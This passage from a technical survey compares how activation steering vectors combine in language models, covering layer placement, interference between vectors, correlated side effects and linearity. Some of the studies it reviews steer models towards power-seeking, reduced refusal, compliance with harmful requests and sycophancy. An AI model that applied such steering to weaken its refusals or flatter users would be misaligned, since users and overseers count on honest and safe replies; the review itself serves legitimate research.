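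Gurgurov and colleagues compared their judge, Qwen3-8B, with two larger models on 47,580 replies from each of two steered models. In 91.4 to 92.7% of cases, the judges agreed on whether the reply succeeded. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.828 and 0.855. This agreement is high, but all three judges belong to the Qwen3 family and may make the same mistakes. A Qwen3 model also wrote many of the example replies that Gurgurov and colleagues used to train their own steering method, so a Qwen3 judge might favor the style the method learned.

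Both checks compare models with other models, and two models can agree on a rating that a human reader would reject. In another of Ghasemi and colleagues' examples, ORBIT steered the reply about sustainable living towards caution alone. GPT-4o-mini scored the steered reply 8 for caution, up from 3 for the unsteered reply, and scored both 95 for coherence. Yet the steered reply contains the advice to "be mindful of energy usage when using electronics" twice in one sentence.

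## One layer or several

A developer who combines steering vectors can add them all at one layer or each at a different layer. Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) tried both on Llama 2 7B Chat in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, and later studies often refer to their result.

They made mean-difference vectors for five attributes: agreeableness, opposition to immigration, wealth-seeking, sycophancy on political questions, and myopia, which is a preference for a small reward now over a larger one later. Each test question has two answers, one of which matches the attribute. For example, one myopia question offers a choice between an 8% chance of $100 today and a 12% chance of $200 a month later. The score is the share of questions on which the model picks the matching answer. Each answer letter is the matching one half the time, so a broken model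 that always gives the same letter scores 50%.

They tested each vector alone at eight layers and 14 coefficient sizes, both adding and subtracting it. They discarded settings where more than 5% of answers were neither option or more than 95% were the same option. Layers 10 and 15 worked best. At layer 15, four of the vectors moved the answers in both directions, by varying amounts. The sycophancy vector had almost no effect even alone, so only the other four attributes were useful for testing whether combining vectors makes them less effective.

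### Merging five vectors into one

Van der Weij and colleagues merged the vectors in eight ways, by taking the sum or the mean, multiplying each vector by its own tuned coefficient or leaving it unscaled, and adding or subtracting the result. These choices also change how strongly each vector is applied. When the merged vector is added at layer 15, the effective coefficients are as follows:

| | Agreeable-ness | Anti-immigration | Myopia | Wealth-seeking | Sycophancy |
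|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each vector alone | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Weighted sum | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Unweighted sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted mean | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Unweighted mean | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Merging largely failed. Only myopia still shifted substantially in the intended direction, and not in every version. Subtracting the weighted sum made the model more myopic than it was without steering. No merged vector had a substantial effect on wealth-seeking. The effect on immigration was mostly reversed, so adding the merged vector tended to lower the score and subtracting it tended to raise it. Some merged vectors made the model give the same answer nearly every time.

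The two means provide little evidence about interference, because averaging cuts each vector to a fifth of its strength, and the effects would have looked weak even if all five vectors had been orthogonal. The two sums are better evidence because they give the wealth-seeking and anti-immigration vectors the same coefficients they had alone, so reduced strength can't explain why those effects disappeared or reversed.

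Another problem with subtracting the weighted sum is that the search had given the sycophancy vector, the only one that didn't work, a coefficient of −5 for subtraction, while the other four had coefficients between −0.5 and −2. If the vectors were orthogonal and equally long, the sycophancy vector would have made up 80% of the sum's squared length.

### Spreading the five over five layers

To steer at several layers instead, van der Weij and colleagues added the myopia vector at layer 11, wealth-seeking at 12, sycophancy at 13, agreeableness at 14 and anti-immigration at 15. They multiplied all five vectors by one global coefficient, which they varied from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.05.

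Myopia and wealth-seeking responded about as strongly as they had to their own vectors alone. Agreeableness and anti-immigration responded less strongly and less reliably. Small coefficients moved agreeableness in the wrong direction, and the anti-immigration vector worked only at small coefficients. The damage to the model was mild. At a coefficient of 1 or −1, its next-token accuracy on ordinary text and code dropped by a couple of percentage points.

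The researchers had also expected problems with adding vectors at different layers, since a vector added at layer 11 changes the activations to which the next vector is added at layer 12. They conclude that this matters less than the change of direction caused by merging the vectors.

But they tuned the two methods differently. They tested separate injection at 81 strengths, so readers can pick the best result from the curve, but they tested each merged vector at only one strength per layer. On the other hand, the separate vectors had to share a single coefficient, and the search for good layers had skipped layers 11 to 14. The fairest comparison within the study is between the unweighted sum and separate injection at a global coefficient of 1, because every vector then has a coefficient of 1 in both, although the layers still differ as well as the method.

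### Early successes with two vectors

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) put vectors at separate layers because van der Weij and colleagues had merged vectors without success. Each vector stands for an instruction that a program can check, such as a format, a maximum length or a forbidden word. Stolfo and colleagues make each vector by comparing requests with and without the instruction, then choose the best layer for it. In Phi-3, this was layer 18 for JSON output and layer 28 for capital letters.

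They steered Phi-3 for a format and a length together, and for lowercase text and a forbidden word together. The model followed both instructions in each combination more often than it did without steering. They did not run the same vectors at a shared layer, so the experiment shows that separate layers can work, but not whether a shared layer would have worked as well. They expect trouble when the instructions conflict.

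Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, had success with a single layer. They trained each vector to make replies with a given attribute more probable and replies with its opposite less probable, rather than averaging activations. They then added two such vectors together at one layer of the same Llama 2 model, pairing power-seeking with wealth-seeking, and hallucination with the model's willingness to let its goals be changed for the worse. GPT-4 rated how strongly the replies showed each attribute, from 1 to 4.

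| Attribute | Unsteered | Own vector | Both vectors of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.67 | 2.38 | 2.67 |
| Wealth-seeking | 1.46 | 1.89 | 2.30 |
| Accepting worse goals | 1.50 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| Hallucination | 1.37 | 2.64 | 3.24 |

Every score rose when the partner vector joined in. This counts as interference too, though here it happened to help.

Overlap between the vectors could explain the results for the first pair. Adding the wealth-seeking vector raised the power-seeking gain by 41%, and adding the power-seeking vector raised the wealth-seeking gain by 95%. If each score rises in proportion to the push along its own vector, the product of these two increases equals the squared cosine similarity, whatever the lengths of the vectors. That gives a cosine of about 0.62, which is believable for attributes as close as power and wealth. The same calculation for the other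 pair gives 1.12, which is impossible because a cosine can't exceed 1. Either the ratings are too noisy for this calculation or something besides overlap affected the scores.

Van der Weij and colleagues failed to preserve wealth-seeking in a merged vector at layer 15 of this model, but Cao and colleagues succeeded at the same layer. Sharing a layer therefore does not by itself prevent a behavior from being preserved. The two studies differ in the number of vectors, how they were made, which vectors were combined with wealth-seeking, and whether scoring used answer letters or free text. Any of these could explain the different results.

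### Language, brevity and refusal

Kang and colleagues, the source of the brief and faulty German answer about vaccination, ran the broadest test of separate layers. They used two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion. Their attributes were language (nine targets besides English), brevity, and reduced refusal, meaning a lower tendency to decline requests.

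Kang and colleagues tried each vector alone at four layers and five strengths. Language steering worked best at the earliest of the four layers and failed almost completely at the latest, at every strength. The other two attributes generally did best at the second-earliest. They used these layers when combining the vectors and scored each combination with a harmonic mean that includes the relevance of the reply. For comparison, they also tried asking for the attributes in the prompt.

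| Combination | Steering compared with prompting |
|---|---|
| Language and reduced refusal | Better on average in all four models |
| Language and brevity | Generally worse on average, with more spread between languages |
| All three | Better in all four models, with more spread than either pair |

They conclude that adding vectors together is reliable when each is added at its own best layer, and that this may be possible because the vectors are nearly orthogonal. The cosine similarities between the three kinds of vector stayed close to zero at all depths.

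The three-vector combination gives less support for separate layers than it seems to, because the brevity and refusal vectors shared a layer in every model and only the language vector was added at a different one. If the combination counts as a success, it also partly supports summing vectors at one layer. Kang and colleagues didn't test brevity with reduced refusal as a pair, the only pair their layer choices would have summed at a single layer.

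Prompting is also a poor baseline for combinations that include refusal. Models often refuse despite an instruction not to, so the prompted score would be low even without combining attributes. Kang and colleagues couldn't use the prompted replies as a reference for length because frequent refusals made them artificially short. The combination our insurer wants, language and brevity, doesn't have this problem, and steering generally did worse than prompting on it.

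The cosines are near zero and vary little, so they can't explain much of the difference between the pairs. The paper points to a slight positive similarity between language and brevity at late layers. But its experiments added the vectors at early and middle layers, and a positive cosine strengthens both pushes instead of cancelling them. With the coefficients used on the smaller Llama model, 4 for language and 6 for brevity, a cosine of 0.1 at a shared layer would raise the pushes to 4.6 and 6.4. This could matter if it made the steering too strong, but the increase is small compared with the steps between the tested strengths.

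The cosine similarity between steering vectors doesn't reliably predict how they affect behavior. At early layers, the vectors for different languages have cosine similarities of roughly 0.6 to 1, yet steering there gets the model to produce the intended language.

Kang and colleagues found that in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding the refusal vector made language steering worse only for German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors were most similar to the refusal vector at late layers. They call this preliminary, and the relationship isn't perfect across their results.

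The brevity measure may explain part of the language pair's poor results. The score is the percentage by which the reply's token count falls below a baseline. If the baseline is the unsteered English reply, languages that need more tokens are at a disadvantage. If Korean needs 1.5 times as many tokens as English for the same content, a Korean reply with half the content of the English one would score 25% for brevity instead of 50%. The paper also mentions tokenization as a possible cause. For the triple, the baseline was instead the smaller Llama model's replies when steered for language and reduced refusal, so the brevity scores of the triple and the pair aren't comparable.

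Above all, they report no run that adds both vectors at the same layer, so their results don't show that adding two vectors at different layers reduces the interference between them. The results do show that language vectors work better at early layers than at late ones.

### Strength as the hidden difference

Two other studies from 2026 do compare shared and separate layers, and they come to different results.

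In *SYNC*, Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026) steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for seven undesirable traits, split into a group of four and a group of three. They tested both mean-difference vectors and vectors trained by Cao and colleagues' method. For each trait, they measured how much a judge's score rose per unit of coefficient. Steering at separate layers gave a steeper slope than using a merged vector in 17 of 28 cases. The advantage appeared only on Llama, where separate layers did better in 11 of 14 cases, compared with 6 of 14 on Mistral.

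The merged vector here is an average, so in the group of four, each vector gets a quarter of the coefficient it gets at its own layer. On Llama with mean-difference vectors, the average slope in that group was 0.096 for separate layers and 0.016 for the merged vector. If slopes are proportional to strength, dividing by four lowers 0.096 to 0.024, which accounts for about nine tenths of the gap. Wicaksana and colleagues interpret results like these as destructive interference, but testing the sum instead of the average would have shown how much interference there was.

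In the other group, which used the trained vectors, the merged vector had a third of the strength but did nearly as well on Llama as vectors at separate layers for hallucination (1.38 against 1.52) and equally well for sycophancy (0.73 for both). The vectors in this group may reinforce one another, as in Cao and colleagues' pairs.

SYNC chooses a new layer for each vector at every token, adding the vector where the current activations are turning towards its trait. In the paper's illustration, the most receptive layers shift during a reply, so any fixed assignment would be a compromise. SYNC had the steepest slope in 21 of the 28 cases. But in the paper's ablation, most of the gain came from another part of the method, which adds the averaged vector at every layer while the model processes the prompt. The methods SYNC beat apply their vectors far less widely. Choosing layers at every token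 improved the slopes significantly in only one of the four combinations of model and vector type tested.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, found no clear benefit from applying the vectors at separate layers. They combined pairs of writing styles, such as sarcasm or rhyme, in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They tuned each style alone, at layer 16 or layer 20, by raising its strength as far as the text stayed coherent. A GPT model then scored the pairs from 0 to 100. The "styles" columns average the scores for the two styles.

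| Method | Qwen: styles | Qwen: coherence | Llama: styles | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Mean of the tuned vectors | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Mean of unit vectors, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Mean of unit vectors, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

A single vector scored about 76 on Qwen and 72 on Llama, so every method lost much of the effect. Using separate layers gave the lowest coherence of these four methods in both models. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that vectors at different layers amplify each other's effects, while the model can balance competing vectors if they are added at the same layer.

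A simpler explanation is the difference in strength. Each vector had been tuned close to the highest strength the model could tolerate from that vector alone, and the separate-layer method applied two of them at full strength. Taking the mean of the tuned vectors halves the strength of each. The unit-vector methods use a coefficient of twice the average vector length and then also take the mean of the two vectors, so each ends up at about its natural length. That corresponds to a coefficient of about 1, whereas the tuning started from coefficients between 1 and 5.

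The layers were hardly separate either. If two styles had the same best layer, the separate-layer method moved one of them down by one layer. If their best layers differed, the mean of the tuned vectors was by definition the same as the separate-layer method. Comparing these two rows therefore tests a one-layer gap and a twofold difference in strength together.

As more styles are added, each one makes up a smaller share of the mean. Consistent with this, Subbiah and colleagues found that with up to four styles, replies steered with unit vectors stayed coherent but expressed each style less. They note that the coefficient probably has to rise with the number of vectors.

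### What a gap between layers can change

Giving some attributes their own layer still makes sense, because a model does different work at different depths and a vector can only affect the layers after it. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that language vectors added near the end have too little of the model left to influence. Other attributes may not have a usable direction until the middle layers. If the vectors share a layer, at least one may be far from its best position. The developer then has to raise its coefficient to get the same effect, which makes the text more likely to degrade. Separate layers would avoid this problem even if the vectors never interfered with each other.

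Whether they also reduce interference depends on the layers in between. Suppose the insurer adds the German vector v₁ at layer 6 and the brevity vector v₂ at layer 14, both of length 1. By layer 14 the activation has changed from h to

h + α₁v₁ + r

The extra term r is everything that the layers in between have written differently because of the German vector, including any part of it they have removed. After the brevity vector goes in, the activation is

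h' = h + α₁v₁ + r + α₂v₂

Adding both vectors at layer 14 would give the same expression without r. With c for their cosine similarity, the total push along the brevity direction is

α₂ + α₁c + r · v₂

The first two terms are the same as for a sum at a single layer. Moving the German vector to an earlier layer does not remove the overlap, and it adds a third term, which can help or hurt.

If a brevity vector and a German vector both have coefficients of 4 and the cosine between them is −0.45, adding them at the same layer reduces the push towards brevity from 4 to 2.2, because the German vector contributes −1.8. If they are added at different layers, the layers in between can change that contribution. Halving it raises the push towards brevity to 3.1, while increasing it by half, to −2.7, lowers the push to 1.3. This change can't be calculated from the angle between the vectors. It can also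 be large, as in Deng's twelve-layer injection, where the model's response seems to have added more length than the vectors did.

The gap between the layers mainly helps the earlier vector. Between layers 6 and 14, the model processes the push towards German without interference from the brevity vector. The brevity vector was made from examples run through an unsteered model, but it is added to an activation that the German vector has already changed.

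This predicts that vectors added at later layers are disrupted more, and the results of van der Weij and colleagues fit. Myopia and wealth-seeking, at layers 11 and 12, kept their effects, while agreeableness and anti-immigration, at layers 14 and 15, did not. But the order may be a coincidence. Agreeableness and anti-immigration had lower tuned coefficients than myopia for adding at layer 15, so a global coefficient of 1 or 2 may have been too strong for them. Repeating the experiment with the order reversed would show whether layer order caused the difference.

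Their layers were also direct neighbors. After layer 15 the stream contained all five vectors, and at most four layers had responded to the first one. If overlap had been the main reason merging failed, most of that overlap should have been present here too, unless vectors for neighboring layers overlap less than vectors for the same layer. The paper doesn't report the cosines needed to check this.

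Steering in separate layers works much better when the interference happens inside a layer. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes a model in which each layer has a router that picks a few specialized subnetworks, called experts, for each token. Steering towards an expert for time and one for geography separately raised their measured effects by 567% and 44%. When both were steered together in the same layer, the increases were only 41% and 35%. When the expert for time was steered together with another expert three layers later, the increases were 513% and 18%, compared with 567% and 19% separately. The paper attributes the loss within a layer to the router, whose choice among all the experts changes when one is steered. An overlap between ordinary steering vectors isn't confined to one layer, so these figures are at most an analogy.

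Testing whether a gap between layers helps requires a more careful same-layer baseline than studies usually use. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026), for example, sums the vectors at layer 10 with a multiplier of 3, settings chosen for single behaviors. Such a sum may fail because it is too strong, or because the layer suits only some of the attributes.

The insurer could separate these causes with nine runs. It would test the German vector alone at layers 6 and 14, the brevity vector alone at the same two layers, all four ways of placing the two together, and the unsteered model, keeping the coefficients fixed throughout. The single-vector runs show how strong each vector's effect is at each layer. If the brevity vector at layer 14 loses less of that effect when the German vector is added at layer 6 than when it is added at layer 14, separating the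 vectors has reduced the interference. If the loss is the same, the insurer should still keep the German vector at layer 6, but it would have to deal with the overlap some other way.

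## When moving one attribute also moves another

A single steering vector can change attributes that nobody meant to steer. If the insurer's warmth vector also makes replies more flattering, the problem exists before a second vector is added, and giving the flattery vector its own layer won't solve it. These side effects can also add up, so four vectors that each raise flattery a little may together raise it a lot.

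### Where the links come from

Some links come from the examples researchers use to build the vector. Suppose the insurer takes its warm replies from one employee and its cold ones from another, and the warm employee also tends to agree with customers. The mean-difference vector then contains agreement as well as warmth, even if the model represents the two separately. A related fault, using the same speakers for different emotions, produced about a third of the similarity between Kuli's emotion vectors.

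The unwanted attribute can even account for most of a vector's effect. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) tested several families of vectors that change how much risk a model takes, including one derived from task instructions and another from the model's own choices. Removing twelve directions related to cues about quantities left only 32% of the instruction vectors' effect on behavior, compared with 74% for the choice vectors. Most of the instruction vectors' apparent effect on risk appetite therefore depended on those cues.

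Other links come from the model's training text. People who write kindly to someone in distress often agree with them too, so a model may learn to link kindness with agreement. Building the steering vector from better examples wouldn't break this link, because it is in the model.

Attributes can also be linked by their meaning. Insults are hostile, so toxic text is almost always negative in tone. A brief reply about a health insurance policy has to leave out some of the policy's exclusions, so it is less complete. No change to the training text would fully separate attributes like these.

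### How to find the source of a link

The insurer can check its examples by rebuilding the warmth vector from replies that it has matched for flattery. It would need four sets of replies to the same questions: warm and flattering, warm and candid, cold and flattering, cold and candid. With m for the average activation on each set, the matched vector is

v(warm) = ½ [m(warm, flattering) − m(cold, flattering)] + ½ [m(warm, candid) − m(cold, candid)]

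Within each pair of brackets, both sets are equally flattering, so flattery should drop out of the difference.

Suppose an activation had two numbers, one for warmth and one for flattery, each 1 if the attribute is present and 0 if not. If 80% of the insurer's warm replies flatter the customer and 20% of the cold ones do, the ordinary mean-difference vector is (1, 0.6). With a coefficient of 4, it raises flattery by 2.4. The matched vector is (1, 0), so it doesn't change flattery.

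If the matched vector no longer makes the model's replies more flattering, the examples caused the link. If it still does, the link is probably in the model or in the meaning of the attributes. One way to tell these two apart is to see whether people can write text that breaks the link. Writers can easily produce replies that are both warm and candid, so warmth doesn't entail flattery, but they would struggle to produce text that is both toxic and cheerful. Further training on warm, candid replies should also weaken a link that the model learned from its training text, but training can't remove a link that comes from the meaning of the attributes.

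Steering each attribute in turn and measuring the other also helps identify the cause. If the only cause is overlap between two vectors of equal length, each should shift activations by the same amount along the other's direction, because cosine similarity is symmetric. Entailment between attributes, however, often runs only one way. For example, toxic text is negative, but most negative text isn't toxic.

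The link between the two attributes may even come from the scoring. If a judge model scores kindness as flattery, the results will show a side effect that readers wouldn't notice. The insurer can check for this by having the judge score warm, candid replies written by people.

### Side effects in steered summaries

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, found few links between attributes when they used closely matched examples. They steered summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability, in thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They built each mean-difference vector from 100 pairs of texts designed to differ mainly in the target attribute, then checked whether the vector also changed the other attributes.

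Braun and colleagues report only one clear case. In a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, steering for toxicity also made the summaries more negative, while steering for sentiment didn't significantly change toxicity. They point out that toxic content is commonly negative but negative content isn't inherently toxic, so the effect seems to come from how the two attributes are related in meaning.

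But the sentiment vector's lack of effect on toxicity is weak evidence that the two attributes are separate, because the models rarely produced toxic summaries. In the smallest Llama model, the average toxicity score was 0.00 without steering, 0.00 with the toxicity vector at a strength of 1, and 0.10 at a strength of 2, where the text was already degrading. If the toxicity vector could barely raise the score, a sentiment vector would hardly have raised it even if the two attributes were closely linked.

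Strong steering also reduced accuracy. At strengths above 2, the models' outputs began to include made-up facts that suited the attribute. This happened much more often for sentiment than for readability. A developer who checks only the other steered attributes would miss these errors.

### Side effects on safety

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) conducted the broadest survey of side effects, *STEERINGSAFETY*. They steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, towards more compliance with harmful requests, less hallucination or less bias. They measured the effects on 17 datasets covering seven areas: harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behavior, reasoning, honesty and factual accuracy, and moral and political judgment.

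One study compared CAA with four other steering methods. PCA adds the direction along which the activations vary most, and LAT adds directions at a series of layers. DIM and ACE remove the activation's component along a mean-difference direction, and ACE also adds a correction.

Siu and colleagues summarize the side effects as the root mean square change across the n datasets outside the steered area:

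E = √[(1/n) Σ (steered score − unsteered score)²]

Squaring prevents gains and losses from cancelling, but the average can still hide a large change on one dataset. For example, a change of 40 points on one of 16 datasets, with no change on the others, gives an E of only 10.

Social behavior and moral and political judgment changed most, whatever the steering target. The highest average for any area was above 10% in the Llama model and about 5% in the other two. In the worst case, a social behavior degraded by 76%. Reasoning changed by less than 2% on average. Some of the specific side effects were hard to predict:

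| Steering target | Some of the side effects |
|---|---|
| More compliance with harmful requests | More sycophancy and more attempts to keep the user talking. With DIM, Llama and Qwen were less likely to subtly change an opinion when rephrasing it. |
| Less hallucination | Political answers moved to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama. |
| Less bias | Hallucination rates changed unpredictably in Gemma and Qwen. |

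Siu and colleagues call any unintended change entanglement, so their measure also includes general disruption from strong steering. By default, they reject directions that change a model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions. When they dropped this filter, side effects often more than doubled, which suggests that disruption can account for a good part of them. Disruption probably doesn't explain all the side effects in the filtered results, because a badly disrupted model should also reason worse.

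Some side effects also depend on the method. On Llama, both PCA and CAA reduced extrinsic hallucination, meaning claims that neither the prompt nor the training data supports. PCA also reduced intrinsic hallucination, meaning claims that contradict the prompt, but CAA increased it. If the model had a fixed link between the two kinds of hallucination, both methods should have changed intrinsic hallucination in the same direction. The methods differ in their example format, the tokens they steer and how they find a direction, and any of these differences could be responsible.

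### The Big Five personality traits

Personality traits are a harder case, because people's scores on them are correlated too. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* computed mean-difference directions for the Big Five traits from text labelled as high or low on each trait, with 5,000 examples per label. It reports these cosine similarities:

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness |
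|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.33 | | | |
| Extraversion | 0.68 | 0.04 | | |
| Agreeableness | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.25 | |
| Neuroticism | −0.48 | −0.41 | −0.46 | −0.55 |

Four of the traits have positive cosines with one another, and neuroticism is opposed to all four.

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested whether removing this overlap would make the traits independent. They steered 8-billion-parameter Llama and Mistral models towards and away from each trait while asking interview-style questions from a personality inventory. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. Llama's answers scored 3.1 points higher on openness when the model was steered towards openness than when it was steered away from it, and 3.5 points lower on neuroticism.

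They then replaced the five directions with the closest set of mutually orthogonal ones and repeated the test. Averaged over the five traits, and ignoring signs, the differences were:

| Model | Directions | Target trait | Most affected other trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Original | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Llama | Orthogonal | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Mistral | Original | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Mistral | Orthogonal | 2.3 | 2.2 |

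Bhandari and colleagues conclude that orthogonal vectors don't guarantee independent behavior. They suggest that the model learned correlations between the traits from its training data, so that steering moves it along a broader social axis.

Their method removes less overlap than it seems to, though. It makes the new directions orthogonal to one another, but not to the original directions. For two unit vectors with a cosine of c, each new vector has a cosine with the other original vector of

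½ [√(1 + c) − √(1 − c)]

For openness and extraversion, with c = 0.68, this is 0.37. If the original extraversion direction is the one that affects behavior, more than half of the overlap remains. Like the earlier paper, Bhandari and colleagues project each vector onto a smaller set of shared dimensions before adding it. If they kept fewer than five dimensions and projected after orthogonalizing, the vectors they added can't all have been orthogonal.

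Removing nearly half of the overlap shrank the largest side effects by only 7% on Llama and 15% on Mistral. If overlap had caused all of the side effects, they should have shrunk by nearly half. Something else must also link the traits, and it could be the model, the examples or the judge. The experiments didn't include human ratings or vectors rebuilt from examples matched on the other four traits. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, might rate a cheerful, well-organized answer as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. The scores also seem to average only eight to ten answers each, so small differences between the methods mean little.

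Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, instead found that the directions for five personality traits were approximately orthogonal. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano. They then used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted each trait score from the model's activations.

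The two results can both be right, because regression and mean differences can give different vectors for the same attribute. In the two-number example, the ordinary mean-difference vector for warmth is (1, 0.6), since warm replies in the data also tend to be flattering. A regression that predicts warmth from the two numbers gives (1, 0), because the flattery number doesn't improve the prediction once the warmth number is known. Regression can therefore separate attributes that occur together in the examples.

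But the regression directions were better at detecting traits than at controlling them. They cleanly separated adjectives for the high and low ends of each trait, including adjectives not used to find the directions. To test steering, Frising and Balcells gave the model five extraverted and five introverted statements and asked it to choose the five that fitted it best. The best vectors moved its choices steadily from one kind to the other. The vectors had no observable effect when the prompt also described an extraverted character, and little observable effect on open-ended answers.

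A direction can detect a trait well even if the model doesn't use it to choose its words. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes two orthogonal directions at the same layer that predicted their traits equally well, but only one could steer the model. Frising and Balcells found nearly orthogonal detectors, but this doesn't show that the five traits can be steered independently. Their forced-choice test offered only statements about extraversion, so it couldn't reveal side effects on the other four. *The Steerable Self* compared methods on small Llama models and found that adding activation vectors gave the most consistent control for both raising and lowering traits, increasing trait scores by about 25% at the best layer.

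### Warmth and flattery without steering vectors

Training can produce the same side effect that the insurer fears from its warmth vector. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues retrained to sound warm also affirmed more false beliefs. Because the retraining involved no steering vectors, the link between warmth and sycophancy can't merely be a fault in how researchers extract the vectors. The finding also fits the steering result from Ogasawara and colleagues, in which subtracting flattery removed much of the warmth too.

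This result doesn't fully rule out the examples as a cause, because training needs examples too. If the warm replies were also more agreeable in content than the ones they replaced, the models would have learned agreement directly. The more closely the warm replies kept to the content of the originals, the more strongly the result suggests a link inside the model. The insurer should use matched examples for training as well as for steering.

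### Noise to remove or structure to keep

Researchers who treat entanglement as noise can point out that it often depends on how the vector was made. Using different speakers reduced the similarity between Kuli's emotion vectors, and two methods with the same target had opposite side effects on hallucination. Braun and colleagues, who used closely matched pairs, found only one clear link among their four attributes. Vectors can also keep most of their effect when an overlap is removed. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, the instruction vectors and the choice vectors kept about 92% of their effect on behavior after everything they shared was removed. These researchers can also argue that a model should be able to be warm without flattering anyone, since many people are.

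The opposing view is that the shared component is part of the attribute. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* looked for five independent behavioral directions but found one dominant axis of agency, with smaller variations for each trait. The paper compares this axis to the general factor that psychologists sometimes find behind the Big Five personality traits. If a model represents traits this way, removing what the traits share may remove the traits themselves. Kuli's anger vector nearly stopped working without the direction it shared with the other emotions.

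The risk study found something similar for vectors that change how a model describes itself. Vectors made from descriptions of attitudes to risk kept an average of 72% of their effect when the researchers removed their overlap with one other family of these vectors at a time, but only 7% when they removed the overlap with all the other families at once. For vectors made from Big Five profiles, the figures were 76% and 33%.

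A combination of traits may also have content that neither trait has alone. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, scored more than 2,100 fictional characters on eight thinking styles from Jung's psychology. For each of twelve pairs of styles, they made a joint vector from the ten characters with the highest combined score and the ten with the lowest. They then found the weighted sum of the two single-style vectors closest to it. On Llama, the best sum missed the joint vector by 0.38 of its length on average. The same procedure missed joint vectors for unrelated styles by 0.77, and random vectors by 1.00. The single-style vectors explain much of the joint vector but not all. The remainder could be specific to the combination, although averages over ten characters are also very noisy.

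*Activation-Space Personality Steering* argues that some traits share meaning that the model needs to write coherently. It reports that making all five trait directions orthogonal substantially weakened the steering effect, so it removes overlap only between pairs with an absolute cosine above 0.5. In the table above, these pairs are openness with extraversion and agreeableness with neuroticism.

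The later test by Bhandari and colleagues gives this argument only partial support. The steering effect hardly changed when they made the directions orthogonal, but fluency fell. It dropped from 5.0 to about 4.4 out of 5 when they steered towards openness, and from 3.8 to 2.8 when they steered away from openness. They took the 5.0 and 3.8 from the earlier paper instead of measuring them again in the same run. The fluency prompt printed in that paper also asks the judge how strongly the reply shows a trait, so these scores may not measure fluency.

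Both views have good evidence, but for different links. If a link disappears when the insurer matches its examples, there is little reason to keep it. If the link remains, removing it may change what the attribute means. The insurer can check by asking readers who don't know the test's purpose whether the replies still sound warm once the flattery is removed. If they sound polite but distant, some of what readers took for warmth was flattery. The steering vector would then represent something narrower than warmth, such as courtesy, which a health insurer might well prefer.

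## Whether the effects of steering add up linearly

The claim that steering vectors combine linearly can mean three things. Suppose the insurer has one vector for brevity and one for warmth. The vector claim is that a vector built directly from replies that are both brief and warm would equal the sum of the two. The logit claim is that the two vectors' effects on each token's logit add, so if the brevity vector raises a token's logit by 1 and the warmth vector raises it by 0.5, together they should raise it by 1.5. The behavior claim is that their effects on finished replies add, so if the brevity vector shortens the average reply by 60 words and the warmth vector lengthens it by 20, together they should shorten it by 40.

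Evidence that steering effects add linearly by one measure is often weak evidence that they do by another. Effects on logits could add perfectly while effects on behavior don't, because the model turns logits into probabilities and then into text, and neither step is linear.

### The interaction term

One formula covers all three claims. Let h be the activation, let a and b be two steering vectors already multiplied by their coefficients, and let f be any number that depends on the activation, such as a logit or a judge's score. The interaction term is

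I = f(h + a + b) − f(h + a) − f(h + b) + f(h)

I is the joint effect minus the two separate effects. If f is 10 without steering, 14 with a, 13 with b and 17 with both, I is 0 and the effects add. If f is only 15 with both, I is −2. For the vector claim, average activations replace f. I is then the average for replies that are both brief and warm, minus the average for those that are only brief, minus the average for those that are only warm, plus the average for those that are neither.

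For small steps, a second-order approximation shows where the interaction comes from. With g for the slope of f at h and H for its matrix of second derivatives,

f(h + a) ≈ f(h) + g · a + ½ aᵀHa

Putting this into the formula for I cancels every term except one:

I ≈ aᵀHb = Σ aᵢHᵢⱼbⱼ, summed over all i and j

Each entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the slope of f along coordinate i changes as the activation moves along coordinate j. A linear approximation keeps only the slope, so it includes no interaction between steering vectors. Some fine-tuning methods therefore try to keep a model in the range where that approximation holds.

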